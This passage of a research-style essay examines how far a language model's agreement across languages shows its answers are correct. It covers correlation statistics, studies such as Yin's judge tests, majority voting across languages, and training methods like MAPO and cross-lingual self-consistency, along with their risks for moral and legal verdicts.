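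Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) set out this way of reasoning in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They wanted to know how people could test a model that is better than they are at the task. Nobody can mark such a model's answers, but people can often state a rule that the right answers must obey. If some inputs stand in a relation P, the right answers must stand in a relation Q, and a model f is consistent if

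P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A model is consistent across languages if it gives the same answer to the same question in two languages. This definition assumes that a right answer exists, even if nobody knows it.

They applied the idea to chess, forecasting and law. Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In each of these cases, an amateur can tell that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong.

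In the legal test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers made each criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, it denied bail at first and granted it when the record got worse. The model made a mistake in each of these cases, whether or not the suspect deserved bail.

Fluri and colleagues warn that a model that passes a consistency check may still have errors that the check can't find. Passing one check also doesn't guarantee passing another. When they prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% of pairs to 2.9%, but contradictions between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That rise is only about five questions out of 104, but the improvement clearly didn't extend to paraphrases. Likewise, a model that gives the same verdict in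 English and Chinese may still change it when someone rewords the English.

### How much two matching answers are worth

If a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly in each of two languages, and its errors in the two languages are independent, it is right in both 64% of the time and wrong in both 4% of the time. When its answers match, they are therefore right 0.64 / 0.68 = 94% of the time.

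Errors in different languages are unlikely to be independent, because the model uses much of the same internal computation for each. If p is the accuracy in each language and r is the correlation between being right in one and being right in the other, then

P(right, given that the answers match) = [p² + r·p(1 − p)] / [1 − 2(1 − r)·p(1 − p)]

At r = 0.7, the model is right in both languages 75.2% of the time and wrong in both 15.2% of the time, so matching answers are right about 83% of the time, only three points more than a single answer. The model also looks much more consistent, with answers matching on 90% of questions instead of 68%. For a given accuracy, then, agreement between languages is weaker evidence when the model is more consistent, and when the model is perfectly consistent, agreement adds nothing to the evidence from a single answer.

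More languages help less than one might expect. The average of n independent answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains the derivation for answers that all correlate at r, where the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The n answers are then as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

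Ten languages whose answers correlate at r = 0.8 count as 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2, independent answers. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so at that correlation even the 107 languages in the largest dilemma study would count as less than 1.25.

Correlations this strong also occur between different models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses on 400 test items. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open models had errors that correlated at only 0.18, which made them equivalent to 3.75 independent judges. However, their majority vote was right on 60% of the items, compared with 93% for the three stronger models. Hossain and colleagues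 caution that the effective number of judges describes how much independent information a group provides and doesn't predict how often its majority is right.

The r in these formulas is the correlation between errors, not between answers. Two accurate judges give similar answers because both are usually right, and that doesn't make either of them redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect items, since mixing them would make an accurate model look as if it merely repeated itself. Separating them requires an answer key, so nobody can measure r directly on moral questions, and any estimate has to come from other subjects.

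### Testing agreement against an answer key

The most useful data come from *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026). Yin gave four models 419 instructions with two responses each and asked which response followed the instruction better. Every item has a known right answer. The models judged each item in English and in a Chinese translation, with the responses in both orders. Yin reports accuracy and flip rates, from which we can work out the rest of the table.

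| Model | Average error rate | Minimum implied by flips (d/2) | Wrong in both languages | Accuracy when answers match | Correlation of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.2% | 7.2% | 18.2% | 79% | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.8% | 7.1% | 16.7% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.6% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 90% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.0% | 5.6% | 6.7% | 93% | 0.50 |

The true error rates were 2 to 3.5 times the minimum. For every model, matching answers were right only four or five percentage points more often than answers in general. If the errors had been independent, matching answers would have been right 90% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

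Some of the flips may come from GPT-4.1 Mini's translations. Many are probably noise, since swapping the order of the two responses in English changed Claude's choice on 13.6% of items, almost as often as switching to Chinese did (14.2%).

Models can agree across many languages and still be wrong. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025), several models classified the same texts with prompts in seven languages. When all the commercial models gave the same label in all seven languages, that label was right about 97% of the time. For the open models, the figure was about 83%. These figures reflect agreement between models as well as between languages. In a second dataset, the commercial models unanimously gave the wrong label to 2.9% of the texts.

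How reliable agreement is also depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four models, all answering in the same way. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of math problems, but only 77% of the time on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 70% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that includes law. Agreement can filter out mistakes that only some of the models make, but not those they all make, which were much more common on the harder exams.

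On factual questions, disagreement between languages is mostly a sign of the model's uncertainty. For *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (2025), Piratla, Jain and colleagues asked five models each question ten times per language. On 90% to 95% of questions, the answers in different languages varied around the same central answer, and the languages agreed more when the model was more confident. *Rowen* (2024), an early system built on this idea, looks a fact up when a model's answers differ between languages.

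A model's consistent answer can be less accurate than the average of its varying answers. Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when an organisation called Kreeda Bharti was established. At temperature zero, it answered 1986 every time. At the default temperature, its answers varied by several years but averaged 1991.7, close to the correct year of 1992.

A model can also become more consistent by making the same mistakes in different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), Diskind, Trainin and colleagues had models work through a question in 13 languages before answering, whatever language the user had written in. Accuracy rose, and consistency rose six points more than the gain in accuracy could explain. Two correct answers nearly always match and a correct answer rarely matches a wrong one, so most of those six points probably come from questions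 where the model now gives the same wrong answer in both languages instead of two different ones.

The link between accuracy and consistency is weaker when whole models are compared. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola found that the two correlated at 0.39 over six languages and 0.64 in English alone. They had only 11 models, so the 0.39 could easily be chance. In *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, GPT-4o was more accurate than two of Google's open models on GPQA and MMLU-Pro but less consistent. A model's consistency score is therefore a poor substitute for testing its accuracy.

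One result supports treating agreement as evidence of correctness. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines the MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of those cases the test was faulty. These questions have up to ten options, so independent mistakes would rarely coincide. But most tests of moral judgment use yes/no questions, on which two wrong answers always match.

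No published study appears to have checked whether moral verdicts that are the same in every language match human judgments more often than verdicts that differ. Li and colleagues could easily test this, because they already have verdicts in two languages and the Reddit readers' rulings. Farid and colleagues came closest when they grouped languages by how often the models' verdicts differed, separately for dilemmas written in English, in Chinese and by native speakers of each language. The groupings didn't systematically change with the source of the human judgments, which suggests agreement between two languages has more to do with the models than with the people whose judgments they are supposed to match.

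For law, the test would need questions that name the governing jurisdiction, and nobody seems to have run that test either. The 70% on MMLU-Pro is a reason not to assume that results for math problems also hold for legal questions.

### What agreement can't exclude

The Reddit stories show how a bias can be present in both languages without causing verdicts to flip between them. o4-mini's rates of harsh verdicts and its 17.0% flip rate imply that it excused the poster in both languages on 58.3% of the stories, while Reddit's readers excused the poster on only 46.4%. So on at least 11.9% of the stories, the model excused someone in both languages whom the readers had condemned. The readers may be too harsh, but comparing the English and Chinese verdicts would not reveal that the model disagreed with them.

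A model that gives the same answer to every question has a flip rate of zero, so the d/2 bound is also zero, even if half its answers are wrong. Grok came close to this on the Swiss votes. Correcting for chance lowers such a model's score, and Huang's pairs of opposite questions would make it contradict itself within a single language.

Refusals can go unnoticed in the same way. If a researcher drops them, as Barmettler did, a model could decline every difficult question in every language and its consistency score would not fall. If a researcher counted refusals as verdicts, that model would be perfectly consistent on those questions without having judged any of them. It is better to report how often a model refuses in every language separately from how often it refuses in some and answers in others. Refusing in only some languages is an inconsistency that users would notice, because a Romansh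 speaker may get no answer to a question that the model answers in German.

Memorised items also inflate agreement. Changing a detail can reveal memorisation in dilemmas, as it can in statutes. In the trolley problem, a researcher could put the five people on the side track and one person on the main track. A model that still diverts the tram in all its languages is consistent, but its answers fit the original dilemma rather than the one in the prompt.

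### The moral case

If some moral truths hold for everyone, a moral question is like the Swiss tenant's question, and the flip rate sets a minimum for the error rate.

Agreement, however, supports a verdict only if the model is right more often than not. Two independent answers that match are right 94% of the time if each is right 80% of the time. If each is right half the time, matching answers are also right half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, matching answers are right only 31% of the time, so agreement is a reason to doubt the verdict. On factual questions, a test can show whether a model is right more than half the time, but any test on moral questions relies on somebody's moral judgment. Waiting will not settle the paternity-test case, as it will the forecasting questions released with *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2025), whose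 answers will be known in 2028.

Models clearly do better than chance on easy moral questions, for example by condemning torture for fun. But people want a second opinion on hard questions, where accuracy could be much lower, and the panel of four models shows how quickly the value of agreement can fall as questions get harder.

If right answers instead depend on the community, agreement between languages can prove an error. Suppose that one community's norms require a son to ask his parents before he marries and another's don't. A model that gives the same answer in both communities' languages is wrong about one of them. On yes/no questions where the two communities' norms differ, an agreement rate of a implies an error rate of at least a/2, averaged over the two languages. This assumes that each language represents one community, which is often false.

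A cleaner test would tell the model whose norms apply and then ask the same question in several languages, so the answers should match. Even so, they could all be wrong. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a model that offers a Mexican user the American answer in every language. Its answers are consistent but ignore what the user said.

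Two answers may also differ without really conflicting. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, considers whether a model that answers yes in one language and no in another is simply following each language's rules for using a word. If the everyday words for "wrong" cover slightly different cases in English and Japanese, both answers can be true and the d/2 bound no longer applies. The chatbots' replies did not settle this. When told that its answers conflicted, Gemini sometimes denied it, but only in Japanese.

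Agreement is much better evidence on the narrower question of whether a model has a stable view. Suppose one model has a settled view and gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, while another is nearly tied, so its verdict in each language is effectively a coin toss. The first would give the same verdict in five languages about 77% of the time and the second about 6% of the time, so five matching verdicts are roughly 12 times as likely from the model with the settled view.

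Five matching verdicts aren't evidence that a model's view is right or wrong, because a model with a settled wrong view would produce them just as often as one with a settled right view. Confidence that the view is right has to come from somewhere else, such as the reasons the model gives or its record on similar questions that people can check.

A model's answers in different languages are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is true. This dependence matters little when the question is whether the model has a stable view. If a model gives the same verdict in Hindi and English because both languages lead to the same internal process, sharing that process is a large part of having a stable view. The view must also be about the case, so the verdict should stay the same when only the language changes and change when an important fact changes.

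Consistency is sometimes proposed as a substitute for accuracy on everyday cultural questions that have no agreed answer. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* calls it a proxy for robustness in such cases, which is reasonable if robustness means only that the model's position doesn't change with the language. A stable position is useful because someone who has tested the model thoroughly in English can predict more of its answers in Hindi, and because the wealthy parents and their son would get the same ruling. If the ruling were bad, though, neither side would discover that by asking again in the other language.

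## Using agreement to choose or train answers

When a model's answers differ between languages, a developer can choose the most common one or train the model until its answers agree. Neither method needs an answer key, which makes both appealing for moral and legal questions, but most of the researchers who developed them worked on maths problems and factual questions, which should have the same answer in every language.

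### Taking a vote

In *Cross-lingual Prompting*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried an early form of voting with GPT-3.5. They left each question in its original language and told the model to understand it step by step in English, then solve it. They repeated this with other languages in place of English and kept the most common final answer.

On 250 school maths problems in ten languages, voting across languages raised average accuracy from 70.6% to 76.7%. Voting among several solutions in a single language scored about 4.5 points lower than this. On two-option questions about everyday cause and effect, voting across languages raised accuracy from 85.3% to 92.7%.

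Adding a language to the vote raised accuracy if the language made up more than 4% of Common Crawl, the web archive, and lowered it if the share was smaller. Voting also couldn't make up for poor understanding of the question. On problems written in Telugu, accuracy was 52% with voting and 58% when the problems were translated into English with Google Translate.

A small example shows why weak languages can do damage. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time in English, 60% in Hindi and 60% in Swahili, and its errors are independent. The majority is right when at least two of the three answers are right:

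(0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6) + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.324 + 0.432 + 0.036 = 0.792

The majority vote among the English, Hindi and Swahili answers is right 79% of the time, 11 percentage points below English alone. The vote differs from the English answer only when Hindi and Swahili agree on a different one. It corrects an English mistake on 3.6% of questions and replaces a correct English answer with a wrong one on 14.4%.

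If the strongest language has accuracy s and the other two have accuracy p, voting beats the strongest language only when

(p / (1 − p))² > s / (1 − s)

If English is right 90% of the time, Hindi and Swahili would each have to be right more than 75% of the time for a majority vote of the three to beat English alone, assuming the two are equally accurate and errors are independent. If all three languages are 80% accurate, the vote is right about 90% of the time, though less often if their errors are correlated.

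Whether voting helps also depends on the number of possible answers. Two wrong answers to a maths problem are usually different numbers, so they rarely outvote a right one. With the original accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, if wrong answers never match and the English answer wins any three-way split, the vote is right 93.6% of the time. The same vote lowers accuracy on yes/no questions, so success on maths is little evidence that voting will improve moral verdicts. The cause-and-effect result shows that voting can work with two options, but the model needs to be about equally accurate in each language.

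A developer could give more weight to answers in languages in which the model is more accurate. In the yes/no example, the best weights would always select the English answer. On moral questions, nobody knows how accurate the model is in each language, so the developer has no sound way to set the weights.

Voting on legal questions has another problem when the prompt doesn't name a country. In Engel's wedding-caterer dispute, GPT-3.5 mostly favoured adjusting the contract in German and mostly opposed it in French and Italian. A vote among the three languages would usually go against adjustment, even if German law governed the contract.

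### Training a model to match English

Voting requires several answers to every question. With training, the extra computation is needed only once, to change the model so that its first answer in each language is closer to the one the developer prefers.

*MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to prefer the answers closest to an English answer to the same problem. For each maths problem, the researchers sampled one solution in English and several in another language, such as Chinese. A separate translation model then scored each Chinese solution by how probable the English solution would be as its translation. Preference training raised the probability of higher-scoring solutions relative to lower-scoring ones. The researchers repeated the process three times.

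After training, one 7B model's average accuracy on a maths test unlike its training problems rose from 41.2% to 57.4%. On one problem, the original model added two numbers in English but wrongly subtracted them in Chinese, while the trained model added them in both languages. On a second test, average accuracy rose only about two points, and English accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.6%.

The translation score doesn't measure whether the English solution is right, which matters little if the English solutions usually are. Late in training, accuracy in the other languages levelled off, while the problems the model solved in those languages increasingly matched the ones it solved in English.

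Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Align to the Pivot*, dropped the translation model and compared only the final answers. Their model translates a question into English, answers it in the original language, and then answers its own English translation. Matching answers get a reward of 1, different ones 0.1, and badly formatted ones 0. One Mistral model's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 52.5%. Most of the gain came from an earlier stage of ordinary training on worked examples, and the reward for matching added six points. Rewarding answers that matched an answer key instead gave 52.4%, so on this test the model's own English answers were as useful as the key.

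The reason may be that answers in other languages usually did not repeat English errors. They matched the English answer 82% to 98% of the time when it was right, but only 12% to 35% of the time when it was wrong, so the training seldom rewarded a mistake. Shared errors are more likely on questions with only two options. Yin's figures for four models choosing the better of two responses imply that 56% to 72% of a model's errors in either English or Chinese also occurred in the other language. A reward for matching English would have reinforced all of these shared errors.

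Other methods rely on English in less direct ways. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a reward that keeps the reasoning in the user's language while bringing its content closer to the English reasoning. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) applies preference training to open-ended instructions, and its reward becomes more useful as the model's English improves.

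### Rewarding agreement among all languages

A developer can avoid choosing English as the standard by pooling a model's answers across languages. *CALM* (2025) asks a model the same multiple-choice knowledge questions in several languages and trains it to prefer the most common answer, whichever language it came from.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, turned the pool into a reward. They started with 1,000 English maths questions and no answers. The model translated the questions itself and answered each one 32 times in every language. If pₖ(y) is the share of answers in language k that equal y, and there are L languages, then

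q(y) = (p₁(y) + p₂(y) + … + p_L(y)) / L

reward for answering y = log q(y)

An answer that makes up 60% of the pool scores −0.51 and one that makes up 40% scores −0.92, so training favours whichever answer is already more common. The table shows how the average accuracy of two Qwen 2.5 models on maths problems in 11 languages varied with the answers that made up q.

| Answers used for the reward | 1.5B model | 7B model |
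|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| The same language only | 38.7% | 48.8% |
| English only | 40.4% | 61.0% |
| All languages pooled | 40.9% | 59.6% |

For the small model, most of the gain came from making its answers more uniform within each language, and comparing languages added only about two points. For the 7B model, comparing languages added about 11 points, and English alone was slightly better than the pool. A 14B model gained the most, rising from 55.2% to 76.9%. It also improved by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions in several languages, although it had trained only on school maths. Scores fell in a few cases, including the 7B model in Swahili and the 1.5B model in English.

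The small model improved even though only a third of its answers were right at the start. This is possible because wrong answers to a maths problem vary, so the right answer can be the most common one with a fairly small share. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so if 60% of the pooled verdicts on a case are wrong, training on the pool pushes all of them towards the wrong verdict. The reward reaches its maximum, zero, whenever the model gives the same answer every time in every language, whether or not that answer is right.

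Elhady and colleagues leave tasks whose answers nobody can verify to future work, which would include most moral dilemmas.

Gains in agreement can also fail to carry over to a new kind of question. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. A method called DCO produced the largest gains in consistency, but those gains did not carry over to free-text answers. A developer who measured only consistency in the original format would therefore have picked DCO, even though gains from a reward that pooled answers across languages carried over best. Ordinary training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on familiar questions but not the highest consistency.

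### MET and the alternative of cultural fit

Lee and colleagues object to applying these methods to ethics. They argue that training fails in moral decisions when it treats reasoning in other languages as a translation of English reasoning, because cultures apply different moral frameworks. The claim is plausible, but they support it by citing other work and did not test such a method on moral dilemmas.

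The MCLASH dataset contains 1,852 situations and 9,260 character descriptions in six languages. A Qwen model adapted English dilemmas to each culture, for example by replacing Amazon with the Korean company Naver, and native speakers then corrected the results. Each question is about what a described character would think. In one story, a fire chief takes wood from felled trees for himself and blames a misunderstanding, and the question is whether the character would find it acceptable to punish him. The character values ethical conduct in public service but also forgiveness for honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". The untrained model answered yes because it considered only the duty to uphold standards.

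In MET, the prompting method, the model first chooses the most relevant of 37 principles and strategies, such as deontology or weighing harms against benefits, and then reasons from them in the user's language. For the trained version, MET-D, a larger model wrote 500 new dilemmas per language from values in the World Values Survey, with five characters for each. The model being trained answered the dilemmas, and the researchers trained it only on the reasoning that reached the right verdict.

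The results are macro-F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". Prompting alone barely changed the scores of two of the three small models on MCLASH and lowered the third's by almost four points. MET-D raised the average score by 3.7 points, and one model's Malay score by 12.9.

MET is designed for cultural fit and does not compare verdicts between languages. But its labels come from the characters in its stories rather than from what Korean or Malay speakers think. A higher score therefore shows that a model is better at applying stated values to a local story, which is useful, but it does not show that the model's own verdicts are closer to local opinion.

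The evidence that cultures need different principles is weaker. The principles that helped most varied by language, which the researchers link to culture. Contractarianism, the theory that moral rules rest on agreement, helped in Korean and Chinese, which they attribute to Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But with 37 principles and six languages, some of the top results will fit a cultural explanation by chance. Their transfer test also suggests that the differences come from language. Training on Korean raised scores in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi raised scores in Korean by the same amount, probably because the two languages have similar word order. Training on Korean slightly lowered scores in Chinese.

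The table shows how little of this work concerns moral questions.

| Study | What the vote or training favours | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | The most common answer across reasoning languages | Maths, everyday cause and effect |
| She and colleagues | Solutions close to the English one | Maths |
| *CALM* | The most common answer across languages | Multiple-choice knowledge |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same answer as in English | Maths |
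| Elhady and colleagues | Answers that are common in the pool | Maths, some science |
| von Rad and colleagues | Several methods compared | Facts |
| Lee and colleagues | The right verdict for a described character | Moral dilemmas |

### When a model supplies the training signal

A program can check whether two numbers match, but it can't easily determine whether two paragraphs of advice about a mother-in-law reach the same conclusion. A developer would probably use another model to compare the paragraphs or pick the better one, and that model's judgments can also depend on the language.

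Yin tested four such graders in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Their preferences differed from those they gave in English on 10.7% to 14.4% of comparisons. All four were most accurate in English, by about two to six points, so training labels made in Chinese would contain more mistakes.

When Yin showed the graders an answer beside its own translation, they called it a tie 82% to 98% of the time, and otherwise they more often chose the Chinese version. Correcting for a preference for English would therefore not fix the problem.

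Response order also caused some of the instability. Swapping the two responses changed 12.1% of English verdicts on average, and 18.1% of those in mixed text. A developer can reduce this by showing each pair in both orders and both languages and discarding the pairs that get conflicting verdicts. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the filtering also removes many of the close cases that are most useful for training. The graders were judging how well a response followed an instruction, which is usually clearer than whether a moral verdict is sound.

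### Risks for moral and legal answers

Training a model to match its English answers spreads whatever moral views it absorbed from mostly English text to its other languages. Pooling answers across languages doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose English answers favour verdict A 95% of the time, while Hindi, Korean and Arabic answers each favour verdict B by 55% to 45%. Verdict A makes up (95 + 45 + 45 + 45) / 4 = 57.5% of the pool, so training pushes every language towards A, although three of the four favoured B. A model may well be more decisive in English only because it was trained on more English text.

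Training a model to agree across languages can also remove differences that ought to exist. If a question about a lease names no country, different answers in German and Italian may both be right, but a reward for matching answers penalises at least one of them. The model could learn to apply one country's law to everyone. It could also learn to say "it depends" in every language, which would score highly for agreement without helping the user.

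A model can become more consistent without getting better, as the late stages of MAPO's training suggest. This would be hard to notice on moral questions, because there is no accuracy score to level off. Training on agreement also makes disagreement less useful as a warning sign, because a mistake that used to appear in one language may then appear in all of them.

### Limiting the pressure to agree

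The best way to address these objections is to reward agreement only on questions whose answers should not depend on the language they are asked in. Often this means adding missing information to the question.

| Question | Should the languages agree? | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Is an ordinary letter enough to end a lease on a flat under Swiss law? | Yes | Reward the correct answer |
| Is an ordinary letter enough to end a lease on a flat? | Only if the user's country is the same | Reward asking for the country or stating the assumed one |
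| Would this character, with these values, approve of the punishment? | Yes | Reward the correct answer, or agreement if there is none on file |
| Should a son ask his parents before he marries? | Disputed | Leave out |

The sorting requires judgment about law and local norms. Using a model for it would bring back the problem, since even leading models sometimes treat locally settled matters as open. Lawyers and native speakers would do it better, but they cost money, and these methods are appealing largely because they need no human labels.

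Developers should use an answer key rather than agreement where a key exists, as it does for many questions about a named law. Agreement did about as well as the key on maths, but legal errors are more likely to recur across languages, and agreement can't catch an error that recurs in all of them.

Adding questions whose answer should change would guard against a model that always gives the same answer. The Swiss lease question could appear in German and French under the same law, where the answers should match. It could then appear under the law of another country that accepts an ordinary letter, where the answer should change. A model that ignored the law would fail the second part.

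Developers can also use disagreement without training on it. If a model's English and Hindi verdicts conflict, the system could tell the user that the case is close, ask for missing facts or send a legal question to a person. Disagreement then remains useful as a warning sign, but each question takes more computation.

For moral verdicts, researchers could train a model to agree across languages on half of the Reddit stories, then check whether its verdicts on the other half match the readers' rulings more often than before training. If the model became more consistent but matched the readers no more often, the training would have made it more predictable without improving its judgment.
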